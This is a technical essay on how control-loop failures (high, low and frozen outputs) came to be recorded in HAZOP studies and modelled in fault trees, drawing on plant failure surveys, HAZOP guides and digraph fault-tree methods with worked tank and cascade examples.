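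For example, if the outlet valve on the 20 m³ tank cannot close below 37% open, it always passes at least 7.4 m³ an hour. At the normal feed of 10 m³ an hour, the valve has to be half open, so the controller can still set it correctly and the level stays normal. If the feed drops to 5 m³ an hour, the controller lowers its output to zero, but the tank still loses 2.4 m³ an hour and runs dry in about four hours. The tank therefore empties with the output low, whereas in the worksheet's "output low" row it overflowed. None of the three entries describes this fault well, because the valve still moves over most of its range.

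### Were most failures "hard-over"?

Anyakora judged from the operators' comments that most of the failures were "hard-over", including most of those in differential pressure transmitters and impulse lines. The thesis uses the term elsewhere for signals at zero or full scale. If the judgement is right, it is the survey's most direct support for the high and low entries. Some comments fit it well, such as those reporting that a boiler's steam flowmeter was reading full scale and that a thermocouple reading "went to 800+".

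However, Anyakora gave no count of hard-over failures. Judging whether a failure was hard-over means reconstructing the signal from a few words on a job sheet, and many of the comments are as vague as "suspect" or "not working properly". Others describe different faults. Zero error, a constant offset in the reading, appears five times among the listed causes of transmitter failure, and in one case the error was only 3%. By a rough count, six of the 46 printed comments on control valves report a valve that would not open and seven a valve that would not shut properly. Those valves would not leave one end of their travel or could not quite reach it, whereas a hard-over fault drives the valve to one end. Even a careful count would prove little, because Anyakora chose the comments partly to show how operators detect faults.

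The definition of failure also skews the data toward faults that are easy to see. A job sheet was written only when an operator was dissatisfied, and a feedback loop can hide a drifting transmitter, as in the furnace example. At Works A, planned maintenance made up three-quarters of the instrument work, and a fitter who corrected a drifting transmitter during routine calibration probably did not record a fault. Anyakora acknowledged that there were almost no data on gradual failures, which were slow and costly to study.

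Operators' standards varied too. The 21 controllers at Works B had 1.80 faults a year, about seven times the rate at Works A. Most of them worked with a control computer on critical loops, and Anyakora suspected that staff there judged them more strictly. Bellingham pointed out that ordinary control mainly needs a flow reading to be repeatable, because operators can choose a set point that works even if the number is wrong. A steady offset could therefore satisfy an operator for years, but a material balance needs the true value because it compares flows with one another.

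The number of unnoticed faults is hard to estimate. Bellingham cites Skala's suggestion that as many as 1% of process instruments might be in a failed state at any time. At Works A that would have been about 80 instruments. If the same 1% applied to control valves with 0.57 faults a year each, the average fault would have lasted 0.01 / 0.57 of a year, or a little over six days. Some of that time would have been spent waiting for a repair, but faults could also have gone unnoticed for some of it.

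Doria and Jones reached nearly the opposite judgement in *Instrument Reliability*, a 2000 conference paper. They reused the 1971 failure rates but wrote, also without giving a count, that most instrument failures are incipient, meaning they develop slowly. They also thought an instrument that seems healthy but reads inaccurately could be more dangerous than one that has obviously failed.

The two judgements may describe different stages of the same faults. Anyakora wrote that a suitable detection method could have found the hard-over failures earlier, which implies that at least some had been developing for a while. A partly blocked line or a sticky valve may at first cause a sluggish response and later drive a reading or a controller's output to its limit. The operator sends for a fitter at that point, so the job sheet records the last stage. A HAZOP team can reasonably record that stage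 too if it is also the most dangerous, but it is a poor guide to how much warning the plant will get.

### Categories without counts

Repair records are hard to compare with HAZOP entries partly because the two classify different things. Bellingham reports that Lees sorted failure modes under four headings: condition, performance, safety and detection. A blocked line falls under condition, while an output that has gone high falls under performance. Converting a count of blockages into a count of high outputs requires knowing which line was blocked in each case and what the process was doing.

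*The Contribution of the Control System to Loss Prevention*, a review by Lees for the Institution of Chemical Engineers, described failures by their effect on safety. The most obvious result was "a control loop moving in the dangerous direction", or a trip (an automatic shutdown) that failed to act when needed. Failures also made operators distrust their displays and alarms, and made other faults harder to diagnose. The idea of a dangerous direction is close to how a HAZOP team thinks about high and low, since the process determines which direction is dangerous. Lees's description does not include a loop that stops moving. Lees added that operators found most instrument faults themselves, and that the signs were often not obvious.

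A later scheme for collecting failure data used a classification that closely matches the three entries. *Where For Art Thou Failure Rate Data* (Arner and Angstadt, 2001) described a database that the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, was setting up with operating companies. The database classifies complete failures of a loop's control output as "above 100%", "frozen" or "below 0%". "Frozen" means that the valve or other final element does not respond when the measurement changes, whether the fault is in the controller or the valve. The scheme applies the same three states separately to the displayed measurement and the displayed output, so it distinguishes a frozen reading from a frozen valve.

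The scheme has a second list for partial failures, in which the control output is high, low, slow, too fast or erratic, or someone has left an automatic controller in manual. A HAZOP entry such as "output high" does not distinguish an output that is somewhat too high from one past the end of its range. Arner and Angstadt also warned against labelling failures as simply safe or dangerous, because the same failure can be either, depending on the process and the design.

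They did not report how often each mode occurred. The committee derived the modes by listing a loop's functions and asking how each could be lost, so the match with HAZOP is not evidence that real loops usually fail in these three ways. The three entries may seem natural because an engineer can work out without plant data that a signal running from 0 to 100% can be lost completely by going above its range, going below it or ceasing to respond.

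Judging by the plant records, high, low and frozen are all credible descriptions of the reading from a transmitter and its impulse line, and a frozen reading is especially easy to explain by a blockage. For valves, the records support "frozen" better than a sudden move to either end, but they also include many leaks and valves that would not shut fully, which fit none of the three entries.

There is almost no information on how controllers failed. Anyakora listed comments on valves, positioners, impulse lines, transmitters and thermocouples but not on controllers, and tried to exclude faults that belonged to a control computer. The only item in the survey that concerns the control rule, rather than the equipment that runs it, is "controller setting", which presumably means tuning. It had 84 faults, about half as many as the controllers themselves had. A badly tuned controller typically makes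 a loop oscillate or respond too slowly. In the 2001 scheme those would be partial failures, "erratic" or "slow to respond", and a HAZOP worksheet that lists only output high, low or frozen has no row for them.

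## Worksheets and guides: how loop failures entered HAZOP records

The missing rows are partly due to how HAZOP began. Teams were recording a valve and a direction by the 1970s, but early records contain little about controllers and almost nothing about outputs that freeze.

### A method for plants in steady state

ICI developed HAZOP from method study, a way of improving a job by questioning each of its steps. Crawley's *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow* (2018) dates the start to 1964, when ICI's Heavy Organic Chemicals Division applied method study to the design of a phenol plant. Lecture slides by Rausand (2005) give 1963. According to Lihou's *The Role of Hazops in Getting It Right First Time* (1990), Elliott and Owen of ICI's Mond Division published a version for process design in 1968, built on the questions what, how, when and where.

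The early troubles that Crawley describes concerned whole plants. Plants were growing quickly, and the larger ones were hard to start. A para-xylene plant took about three years to reach full capacity, and a vinyl acetate plant closed for good within six months of start-up. In 1968 Ron Fawcett and Frank Mitchell led ICI's trial of the full method on a boiler plant. Nothing in Crawley's account suggests that control loops prompted the work.

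Crawley adds that the original intent was to examine the steady state of a large continuous plant, because the division specialised in such plants. This may be why frozen outputs received so little attention, since a frozen output on the tank does no harm while the feed is steady.

During start-up, the frozen output is no longer harmless. Suppose the valve is 10% open to match a feed of 2 m³ an hour when its signal freezes, and the feed then rises to its normal 10 m³ an hour. The half-full tank gains 8 m³ an hour and overflows in an hour and a quarter, only 15 minutes later than it would with the valve shut.

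HAZOP reached the offshore oil and gas industry in the late 1970s, and teams there again studied mostly the steady state. Crawley thought this was easy to fix by talking through the start-up sequence, which the teams treated as a case of low flow. That would catch some transients, but it wouldn't prompt anyone to ask what happens if a valve stays in the same position while the flow changes.

### "LCV fails open"

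An early entry for a loop failure comes from H. G. Lawley of ICI, who described a study of a proposed alkene dimerisation plant, which joins alkene molecules in pairs, in *Chemical Engineering Progress* in April 1974. ICI's *Safety Newsletter No 68*, issued that September, printed the study's drawing as a puzzle for staff and referred them to Lawley's article for the answers. A pump sends a mixture of alkenes and alkanes through a half-mile pipeline to a settling tank, where water settles out. The mixture then passes through a heat exchanger and a preheater to the reactor, where any remaining water does harm.

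The copy of Lawley's worksheet that circulates online lists "LCV fails open" as one cause of "more flow", where LCV means level control valve. The entry gives the direction in which the valve fails but doesn't mention the controller or its output. With the valve in the pipe that feeds the tank, a low level reading, a controller output stuck at the open end or a jammed stem could each produce the same extra flow. Without knowing which of these had happened, the team could still work out that the tank would fill too fast and the water would have less time to settle.

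ICI's staff knew how to follow a fault through a loop. ICI's *Safety Newsletter No.96*, from February 1977, describes an instrument technician who put furnace A's controller on manual to test the furnace's high-temperature alarm. Behind the panel, furnace B's junction box was now on the left, and the only label was small and close to the floor. The technician disconnected a lead in the wrong box. B's recorder showed a high temperature, B's controller closed the fuel valve, and the furnace tripped. The newsletter compares the effect to a burnt-out thermocouple, so the furnace evidently had the kind of burnout protection that Isaac had described in 1960.

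A worksheet could reduce this chain to "fuel valve closes" under "less heat". That is enough to work out what happens to the furnace, but it leaves out that the display would show the operator a high temperature while the furnace was cooling.

### The first guide and its variants

In the same newsletter, ICI preferred HAZOP's questions to a checklist, because checklists miss any hazard not on them and grow until people are reluctant to use them. A long standard list of instrument faults would have had the same drawback.

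Later that year the Chemical Industries Association, a British trade body, published the first guide to the method. Lihou writes that the guide was based on a report by Knowlton and Shipley of ICI's Pharmaceuticals Division. The newsletter lists a February 1976 report by the same two people, which it says deals particularly with small-scale and batch plants. If this was the report behind the guide, the first published rules drew on plants that seldom run in a steady state, although ICI had devised the method for plants that do. Neither Crawley nor Lihou describes how the guide worded control failures, so their accounts don't show whether it included Lawley's form of entry.

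According to Lihoutech's *Hazard & Operability Studies*, HAZOP spread through the chemical industry only after the 1974 Flixborough explosion, which killed 28 people. Crawley recalls that in the 1980s many study chairs had only a few days' exposure to the method, that each tended to use their own worksheet layout, and that the secretary sometimes wrote down the words without understanding the technology. Uniform wording for loop failures was therefore unlikely.

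In 1990 Lihou, a consultant, adapted the method by recommending a first study at the concept stage, before the detailed drawings exist. Lihou warned that designers may routinely add protective systems without considering how severe "the failure modes of control actions" would be. The phrase is close to the idea behind the high, low and frozen entries, but Lihou doesn't list the modes. In the paper's concept-stage examples, the causes include a high oil level and too high a pressure, but the loop that should have prevented them isn't mentioned.

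The loop does appear in a published list, drawn from real studies, of causes of potentially catastrophic accidents. In one such accident, gas breaks through from a high-pressure separator because of "sticking of the level control valve". As in the Kenexis study, the gas gets through once the liquid has drained away, which would happen if the valve stuck at its normal-flow position and the inflow then fell. This is an example of the third state, frozen, although the valve is stuck rather than the controller's output.

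Lihou also rated the severity of each consequence, *S*, from 0 to 4, with a target of less than one event in 10^S years. A catastrophic event has *S* = 4, so its target is less than one in 10,000 years. If a loop has the 0.1 dangerous failures a year that Beedle discusses, and all of them could cause the event, the safeguards can miss no more than one failure in 1,000. If only half of the failures open the valve, the limit is one in 500. Ratings like these give a team good reason to record the direction of failure, but they can't explain Lawley's entry, because Lihou dates the ranking scheme behind them to the 1980s.

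### What the standard's examples leave out

The oil vaporizer worksheet in BSI's text of the 2001 standard is inconsistent about what fails. It lists a failed flow controller under "more oil flow" but a closed flow control valve under "no oil flow". Both belong to the same loop, and the example does not explain the difference in wording.

Heat also has a control loop, in which a temperature controller adjusts the main burner valve to keep the oil vapour at the right temperature. The only cause given for "more heat" is "Furnace temperature too high", and the only cause given for "less heat" is low output from the furnace. Both do little more than restate the deviation. The temperature controller is not listed as a cause, although one of the recommended actions is to review the safeguards on the gas flow controls.

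This omission could matter, because the safeguard against too much heat is a high-temperature switch that closes the main burner valve. The switch can still shut the valve if the controller's output goes high, but not if the valve itself has jammed open. The plant surveys suggest that sticking was a common valve fault, and listing it separately on the worksheet would have exposed this weakness. A team that recorded the cause as "Furnace temperature too high" could wrongly credit the switch with protecting against a jammed valve.

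Another of BSI's examples, at the opposite extreme, covers an electronic unit that opens and closes a valve by charging and discharging a piezoelectric ceramic, a material that lengthens when charged. The valve sprays a flammable and explosive liquid into a reaction vessel. Under "no charge", the worksheet lists about a dozen causes, including a power cut, broken wires and faults in individual transistors, diodes and capacitors. All of them leave the valve open when it should close. The valve closes early with too much charge and late with too little.

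A HAZOP can look inside the control equipment if the team makes that equipment the subject of the study. BSI notes that the vessel, pipes and pumps belong to a separate HAZOP. The team doing that second study would probably record the dozen electronic faults as one entry, such as "valve fails open".

### Why a valve and a direction were enough

The wording suits the questions because "more flow", "less flow" and "no flow" each need a cause that changes the flow in one direction, and a control valve opening or closing is an obvious one. Crawley recommends that the study leader ask the more concrete question of what would happen if "this control valve 'Y' were to close", which the team can answer without examining how the loop works internally.

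The guide words may have done more than the hardware to produce the high and low entries. A pneumatic valve has one fail position, so a list based only on loss of air would have one direction for each valve. BSI's worksheet lists the same oil valve as failing both ways, because a closed valve fits NO and one open too far fits MORE. The design papers explain why engineers found both failures believable, but a team using the guide words would have looked for both directions even if the plant's valves had no springs.

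The guides also apply the bounding argument, which explains why intermediate valve positions rarely get a row. Crawley's list of prompts for a study of drilling gives valves that "open fully" as a cause of more flow. For less flow, it gives no new causes and refers back to an earlier entry as "a lesser case".

Teams also had reason to keep records short. If a plant has 100 loops and the team records each one as high, low and frozen, that makes 300 rows, or 25 hours of work at five minutes a row. If the team treats the transmitter, controller and valve separately, with three states each, it has 900 rows and needs 75 hours, before considering any pumps or heat exchangers. Until computer programs arrived in the late 1980s, someone also had to write out the records by hand and have them typed, which Lihou called a major drawback.

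Even simple control logic was slow to consult during a meeting. In a study of an offshore platform, Lihou's team had cause and effect tables, which show what each high or low switch shuts down. Tracing the effects through the tables took so long that it became a distraction, and the team went back to listing the actions in words beforehand. For another part of the platform, no one had prepared the tables and the process designer was not available, so the team had to write down what it assumed the switches did and check this with the designer before each meeting.

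HAZOP records may also understate how often teams discussed frozen outputs. BSI allows full recording, which covers every combination of guide word and quantity, and recording by exception, which covers only the problems found. A team recording by exception would not record a frozen output that it discussed and judged harmless in the steady state, so a missing row is weak evidence that nobody thought of it.

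### Starting with the failures

Some practitioners thought the guide words were a tiring way to find such causes. In *Adding Failure Effects to HAZOP* (2008), Feltoe, a consultant in New Zealand, proposed that the team first list the equipment and control failures on each line, work out the effect of each, and then use the guide words to find what was left. Feltoe had done this in about 100 studies. The idea came from batch plants, where a team can ask at each stage what would happen if an item were not in its intended state.

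Feltoe's example is a debutaniser, a column that separates butane and lighter gases from a heavier liquid. Its worksheet lists "FC-1 Fails Hi" and "FC-1 Fails Lo" as causes for the feed flow controller, with similar pairs for the level controller, the temperature controller and a second flow controller. Each entry combines a controller with a direction, but "Hi" describes the instrument's reading. "FC-1 Fails Hi" therefore produces low flow, because the controller responds to the high reading by closing the valve.

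In all eight controller rows, a false high reading drives the real flow, level or temperature down, as the sign rule predicts for direct-acting transmitters. If "high" meant the controller's output instead, the same words would mean *more* flow through an air-to-open valve, so two teams could write identical entries and expect opposite accidents. On this column, that mistake could confuse a high risk with a low one. If the level controller fails high, the level falls and exposes the heater tubes, which could fail and let butane into the hot oil. Feltoe rates this risk as high. If the controller fails low, the level rises and may damage the column's trays. Feltoe rates this risk as low because a separate switch detects the high level.

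The proposal also covers faults that fall short of the end of the range. In another example, a level transmitter "fails high" when its reading is offset above the true level. As with the drifting furnace transmitter, the operator sees nothing wrong. If the transmitter on the 20 m³ tank read 10 percentage points too high, the controller would lower the true level until the display showed 50%, leaving 8 m³ in the tank instead of 10. The tank would run dry only if the offset reached 50 points. Once the level settled, the outlet valve would return to half open and the controller's output would be the same as in a healthy loop, so describing that output as high, low or frozen could not reveal the fault.

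Feltoe did not think valves needed their own rows. In this view, the transmitter's failure is the worst case for the loop because the operator does not know it has happened, so treating the valve as well is needless repetition. This argument for merging loop failures often holds, but it fails where a trip closes the same valve that the controller moves, as on BSI's vaporizer. There, a valve jammed open is the worse case because it disables the trip, while a faulty control transmitter leaves the trip working.

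Feltoe acknowledged that the proposal could discourage lateral thinking, but doubted that much lateral thinking survives the first few days of a long study. A team that applied the ordinary guide words conscientiously should find all the same problems. However, people get tired, and seeing "High Flow" repeatedly does not help them concentrate. Feltoe believed that the new order made omissions less likely, though he called this a subjective view supported by clients' comments. Although the debutaniser worksheet starts with the failures, it has no row for a frozen controller.

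### Dating the three entries

The dated examples use several different forms.

| Record | Cause or failure | What the words describe |
|---|---|---|
| Lawley, 1974 | Level control valve "fails open" | Valve position |
| Lihou, 1990 | "Sticking of the level control valve" | Valve movement |
| BSI, 2001 | Flow control valve closed | Valve position |
| BSI, 2001 | "Failure of flow controller FC" | Controller, no direction |
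| Arner and Angstadt, 2001 | "Above 100%", "frozen" or "below 0%" | Control output |
| Feltoe, 2008 | "FC-1 Fails Hi" or "FC-1 Fails Lo" | Reading |
| Kenexis, 2014 | Valve "too much closed" or "too much open" | Valve position |

None of the HAZOP records in the table uses the words "controller output high", "low" or "frozen". No early worksheet with that wording has been found, so its first use cannot be dated. Arner and Angstadt's list is the closest match and the only one with all three states, but it belongs to a scheme for collecting failure data, not to a HAZOP.

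The three entries most likely began as separate habits that were later combined. Open and closed valves followed naturally from the guide words and were in use by 1974. Stuck valves were familiar from maintenance, and Lihou's list included one by 1990. At some point people began to describe the controller's output instead of the valve, perhaps because computer displays show the output as a percentage. This sequence is an inference from a handful of published examples, and companies' unpublished worksheets could easily contain earlier uses.

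### Studying the control system separately

US safety rules require hazard analyses of processes that contain certain toxic or flammable chemicals, and HAZOP is one of the accepted methods. Freeman (2001), in *Process hazard analyses of control and instrument systems*, observed that such studies usually considered control and instrument failures only "indirectly". The control system appears, if at all, as a cause of a deviation. Freeman argued that a proper review needs particular team members and documents, and that programmable electronic systems raise further questions.

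The guides moved in the same direction. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) published the first edition of its HAZOP guide in 2000, and the second edition, in 2008, added a chapter on computer-controlled processes. Crawley, who co-wrote the guide, called this a significant addition. The third edition, in 2015, put more emphasis on how a process changes over time and on "safe holding positions", in which part of a plant can wait safely after an upset. The textbook chapter *Identifying Hazards and Operational Problems* lists the control hazard and operability study (CHAZOP) as a separate method alongside HAZOP.

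BSI's standard also gives the guide words a second set of meanings for programmable electronic systems. These apply to signals instead of flows, and they do not preserve the familiar division into high, low and frozen. NO means that no data or control signal passes. MORE means that data passes at a higher *rate* than intended, not that its value is higher. OTHER THAN covers incorrect data or control signals, so it would include both a controller output that had wrongly gone to 100% and one that was wrong by 10%. An output that had stopped updating is harder to place. It might count as NO, because no new signal passes, or as LATE.

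In most plant studies, the team does not look at the signals. BSI warns that HAZOP considers only what appears on the design drawing or other representation. A piping drawing shows which measurement a controller uses and which valve it moves, but not the rule that connects them. According to Primatech's *Comparison of First and Second Editions of HAZOP Application Guide, IEC 61882* (2017), the 2016 edition softened the warning. Items missing from the drawing "might not always be considered", and teams can compensate with extra prompts and a final check against a list. The 2016 edition also includes "control" among the additional attributes a team can examine, but this may not mean automatic control, because it defines a control as any measure that modifies risk. It recommends a more rigorous analysis of events in highly interlinked systems, because a team may not follow every consequence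 from one part to the next.

A plant may also stop matching its drawings. Crawley describes two water tanks on an offshore platform where the flow into one had roughly doubled over five years. Its level controller was unreliable, so the staff let the tank's overflow pipe control the level instead. A later upset sent water into the tanks' shared vent, and when the feed stopped, the tank collapsed under vacuum. A worksheet written from the original design would have treated failure of the level controller as the cause and the overflow as the safeguard, but by the time of the accident the overflow was also controlling the level.

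Crawley suggests that a team often has two chances to find a problem, because it may come up under two different guide words. If *S* is the chance of finding it each time and *F* the chance of missing it, the possibilities are

S² + 2SF + F²

The last term is the chance of missing a problem twice. If a team finds 80% of problems at each attempt, it should miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, but only if the two attempts are independent. They might well be independent for a jammed valve, since one deviation could bring it to mind when another had not, but they would not be for a fault in the control rule, because the rule is missing from the drawing both times.

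A HAZOP can also miss design errors. Feltoe lists among the "truths" of HAZOP that it doesn't challenge the accuracy of the design. The team assumes that the designers' calculations and decisions are right, and leaves errors such as a wrongly sized valve to other checks. This assumption does little harm with an ordinary level controller, whose rule is one line of algebra that its designers can test separately. In a learned controller, however, the rule is the part most open to doubt. If the controller closes the wrong valve because its training data did not include the present conditions, no component has failed, and a team following Feltoe's assumption would have no reason to raise the error. OTHER THAN would be the right prompt, but only if someone had put the controller's signals on the list of things to study.

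## Fault trees and loop models: what high, low and frozen each do

In the 1970s chemical engineers began writing programs that traced faults through a plant. A HAZOP team can write "level control fails" and leave the details to discussion, but a program needs every cause and effect spelled out, so the engineers had to define what each failure does to a control loop. Their definitions distinguish sharply between a frozen loop and one that has gone high or low.

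Most of these programs produced fault trees. A fault tree starts from one unwanted event, such as a tank overflowing, and works back to its causes through logic gates. Under an OR gate any one cause is enough, while under an AND gate all of them must occur. *Rules For Modelling In Computer Aided Fault Tree Synthesis* (Hunt, 1992) reports that engineers first used fault trees in 1961, on the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. The method suited electronics because an electrical part could simply be working or not working.

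Process plants are harder to analyse because flows, levels and valve positions vary continuously. Andow, Lees and Murphy pointed out in *The Propagation of Faults in Process Plants* (1980) that a full dynamic model of a plant and its faults would take great effort to build and would leave its users with an infinite number of conditions to try. Analysts therefore divide each quantity into a few states. The paper's examples are a flow that is high, normal or low, and a valve that is jammed open, moving normally or jammed shut, with no state for a valve stuck halfway.

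The same review describes the plain-language "word models" that HAZOP teams use. In one example, more flow raises a level if the level control loop has failed. "Failed" here must mean that the loop has stopped responding, because a failure that opened the outlet valve could lower the level instead. So engineers who knew HAZOP were already describing something close to a frozen loop in 1980, although the example is not a worksheet entry.

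### Drawing the loop as a signed graph

*Computer-aided Synthesis of Fault-trees* (Lapp and Powers, 1977) presented an algorithm that derives a fault tree from a signed directed graph, or digraph. The nodes of the graph are process variables and faults. An arrow runs from each cause to its effect and has a number, called a gain, whose sign shows the direction of the effect. Hunt lists the usual values as −10, −1, 0, +1 and +10, where 1 means a moderate disturbance and 10 a large one.

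The level loop on the 20 m³ tank gives this chain:

level → (+1) transmitter signal → (+1) controller output → (+1) valve opening → (+1) outflow → (−1) level

The gains around the loop multiply to −1, as the sign rule for the hardware requires, so the loop opposes any change in level. A separate arrow with a gain of +1 runs from the feed to the level.

Faults change the gains or override them. Hunt reproduces a valve model by Bossche that has five states:

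| Valve state | Effect on the flow | Value in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Flow follows the signal | Gain +1 |
| Stuck | Flow ignores the signal | Gain 0 |
| Open | Flow is high, whatever the signal | Flow +10 |
| Closed | Flow is low, whatever the signal | Flow −10 |
| Reversed | Flow moves against the signal | Gain −1 |

For the valve, the three HAZOP entries are open, closed and stuck. A reversed valve still responds to every signal but makes each disturbance worse. A small rise in the tank's level would close the outlet valve a little, which would raise the level further, and this would repeat until the valve was shut. A HAZOP team would probably record only the final state, a closed valve.

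A feedback loop needs its own pattern of gates, because following the arrows one at a time leads to a contradiction. Extra feed raises the level, but the loop's response lowers it again. The program has to treat the two effects as cancelling while the loop is working, and then identify what could stop them from cancelling.

### One cause or two

Hunt's thesis extended a fault-tree program that F. P. Lees and colleagues had developed at Loughborough, where Anyakora had earlier surveyed instrument failures. For a feedback loop, the program puts four kinds of cause under an OR gate. Applied to an overflow of the tank, the pattern is

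overflow = S or (D and F) or O or M

*S* is a "spontaneous" failure, here any loop fault that closes the outlet valve. *F* is a "latent" failure, which leaves the valve in its normal position and unable to respond. *D* is a disturbance that a working loop would correct, such as a rise in the feed from 10 to 12 m³ an hour.

*S* can cause the overflow alone, but *F* has no effect until *D* occurs. An *S* fault that closes the valve belongs in the tree for an overflow, and one that opens it belongs in the tree for a dry tank. *F* belongs in both trees, so the frozen row in the tank's worksheet had to sit under "more or less level".

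The AND gate also affects how often the accident happens. Suppose the valve fails closed 0.05 times a year and sticks in place equally often, and that a stuck valve goes unnoticed for a week. If disturbances arrive at random *d* times a year and the fault lasts for a time τ, the stuck valve causes an overflow at a rate of

0.05 × (1 − e^(−dτ))

With ten serious rises in feed a year, dτ is 10/52, or 0.19, and the rate is about 0.009 a year, roughly a sixth of the rate for the valve that fails closed. With one rise a day, almost every stuck valve is exposed to a rise within the week, and the two rates are nearly equal. On these invented but plausible figures, a team could reasonably give little attention to a frozen loop on a steady plant, but not on one whose feed changes daily.

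For a feedforward controller, Hunt drops the AND gate for disturbances in the stream that the controller adjusts. The controller measures one stream and adjusts another without measuring the result, so it cannot detect these disturbances. They get through whether the controller is frozen or working.

The other two terms, *O* and *M*, need no failure in the loop. *O* is an overload, such as a blocked outlet pipe, which no valve position can correct. *M* is a fault that misleads the loop. Hunt's example is a leak between a flow sensor and the valve downstream of it. If the set point is 10 m³ an hour and the leak takes 2, the controller closes the valve until the sensor reads 10 again, and only 8 m³ an hour passes through the valve. The transmitter, controller and valve are working correctly, so a list of loop failures as high, low or frozen would omit this case.

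Ju, Chen and Chang (2004), in *Constructing Fault Trees for Advanced Process Control Systems*, explained the difference between the failures in another way. They sorted faults into four types:

- Type A covers disturbances and partial faults, such as drift or a small leak.
- Type B covers failures such as a sensor reading high or a valve failing closed.
- Type C covers stuck parts.
- Type D covers reversed ones.

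They then observed that a type B failure is equivalent to a type A fault combined with a type C failure in the same equipment. For example, a level transmitter that fails high stops following the level, as a frozen one does, and also sends the controller a false error.

### Which part has failed

The next table applies the three entries to each part of the tank's loop. "High" means a high reading for the transmitter, a high output for the controller and an open position for the valve.

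| Part | High | Low | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmitter | Controller opens valve; tank empties while display shows a high level | Controller closes valve; tank overflows while display shows a low level | Display stays constant; valve stays put if the reading equals the set point, and otherwise travels to one end |
| Controller | Valve opens; tank empties; display shows the fall | Valve closes; tank overflows; display shows the rise | Valve stays put; level changes when the feed does, and display shows it |
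| Valve | Tank empties; controller output falls to 0% | Tank overflows; controller output rises to 100% | Level changes when the feed does; controller output goes to one end without effect |

In the high and low columns, the real level moves the same way whichever part has failed, but only because every part of this loop is direct-acting. On Feltoe's debutaniser, a high reading and a high output would have opposite effects.

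Even on the tank, a high output may be the controller's response to a fault rather than the fault itself, as with the jammed valve described earlier. If the valve fails closed, the output reaches 100% while the tank overflows. In the worksheet's "output high" row, the tank empties instead.

The effects in the frozen column vary more. A frozen controller or valve has an effect only when there is a disturbance, as the AND gate implies, but a frozen transmitter may have one without a disturbance. Hunt's library describes sensor faults as a high, low or missing signal and does not mention a stuck signal, which needs the most care.

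### How a frozen reading becomes a high output

In the earlier tank example, a reading stuck 5 points above the set point drove the outlet valve wide open. An error of 2 points is enough. Suppose the reading freezes at 52% when the set point and the controller's output are both 50%. With a gain of 1 and an integral time of 5 minutes, the output rises at

1 × 2 / 5 = 0.4 percentage points a minute

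It rises the remaining 50 percentage points to 100% in 125 minutes, with no change in the feed and no second fault.

The tank empties slowly at first, because the valve is only slightly too far open. After *t* minutes the opening has grown by 0.4*t* points, which adds 0.08*t* m³ an hour to the outflow. Over those *t* minutes, the tank loses *t*²/1,500 m³. It held 10.4 m³ when the reading froze, so it runs dry after √(10.4 × 1,500), or about 125 minutes. The valve reaches its fully open position just as the tank empties, so an alarm on an output of 100% would come too late to help.

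If the transmitter had frozen at 48%, the output would have fallen to zero in the same time and the tank would have overflowed. The word "frozen" alone does not identify which accident to expect, because that depends on whether the level was above or below its set point when the reading froze.

The output takes longer to reach its limit when the error is smaller, a little over eight hours at 0.5 points and about 42 hours at 0.1 points. A well-tuned loop spends most of its time near its set point, so slow cases may be more common, and an operator on rounds could notice them. But a blocked impulse line may trap its pressure during an upset, when the error is larger.

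This seems to contradict the formal models, in which a stuck part has no effect without a disturbance. Ju and colleagues assume the plant starts steady, with the reading at the set point. A reading that freezes 2 points away from the set point still reflects an earlier disturbance. In their scheme it behaves as a type B failure, because the sensor's output stays at a wrong value and the controller integrates a constant error until its output reaches its limit. The transmitter's last reading therefore determines whether a freeze belongs under the AND gate or can act alone, and neither a drawing nor a worksheet records that reading.

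### Faults that pass between nested loops

In cascade control, one controller sets the target for another. Ju and colleagues studied a heat exchanger in which steam warms a process stream. A temperature controller, the master, sets the target steam flow, and a flow controller, the slave, moves the steam valve to reach it. If the steam pressure changes, the flow controller's fast inner loop corrects the flow before the temperature changes much.

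They traced each type of fault through both loops, assuming that the inner loop was much faster than the outer one. If the temperature sensor sticks, the outer loop stops working, but the inner one still corrects changes in steam pressure. If the valve sticks, both loops stop working, and after a disturbance both controllers' outputs run to their limits.

A stuck flow sensor can make the valve swing between fully closed and fully open for as long as the fault lasts. Suppose the reading sticks at 60% when the master's demand is 50%. The reading is above the demand, so the slave closes the steam valve. The process stream cools, and the master raises its demand, eventually past 60%. The slave then opens the valve fully, the stream overheats, and the master cuts its demand to below 60% again. Ju and colleagues found that a flow sensor stuck at its normal reading causes the same cycling once a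 disturbance enters the outer loop, and they believed nobody had reported this before.

The cycle occurs only if the master's demand can exceed the false reading. If the flow sensor failed at 100% of its range, the demand could never exceed it, and the valve would stay shut. This complete failure would match a familiar HAZOP entry, but a milder one would cause an oscillation that none of the three entries describes. Ju and colleagues' model does not distinguish the two cases because it represents a false high reading only as a moderate positive deviation.

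Ju and colleagues also compared the cascade with a single temperature loop on the same exchanger, with an overly cold stream as the unwanted event. The cascade had 25 minimal cut sets (the smallest combinations of faults that can cause the event) that the single loop lacked, including failures of the flow sensor and the flow controller. But for some disturbances to get through, two parts had to be stuck in the cascade, compared with one in the single loop. They concluded that determining which design was more reliable overall would require failure rates.

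### What a correct tree depends on

Lapp and Powers (1978) wrote in *The Synthesis of Fault Trees* that their algorithm deduces the "combinatorially correct" tree "given the models", which means it should find every combination of causes that follows from the graph. This is an advantage over a tired HAZOP team and over hand-drawn trees, since Hunt notes that two analysts can draw different trees for the same plant. But the algorithm can't account for a cause or state that nobody put in the graph.

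Control loops were an early test of the claim. Lapp and Powers's own example, a nitric acid cooler, provoked so much discussion that they defended it in *Update of Lapp-Powers Fault-Tree Synthesis Algorithm* (1979), maintaining that their analysis was correct and that difficulties over the meaning of terms were hard to avoid. In the same journal issue, Lambert (1979) offered a simpler algorithm for feedback loops. Andrews and Morgan (1986), in *Application of the digraph method of fault tree construction to process plant*, later reported an accurate tree for a butane vaporiser with several control loops. Elliott (1992), in *Computer-assisted Fault Tree Construction Using a Knowledge-based Approach*, still listed the inability to model every type of control loop as a known drawback of digraphs, but noted that others had improved on the original method.

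A basic digraph contains signs and sizes but no speeds, so it cannot show that an inner loop will reach its limit before an outer loop responds. Ju and colleagues had to add this timing information before the oscillations appeared. For the frozen transmitter on the tank, a graph could likewise show that the output ends high, but not whether this takes two hours or two days.

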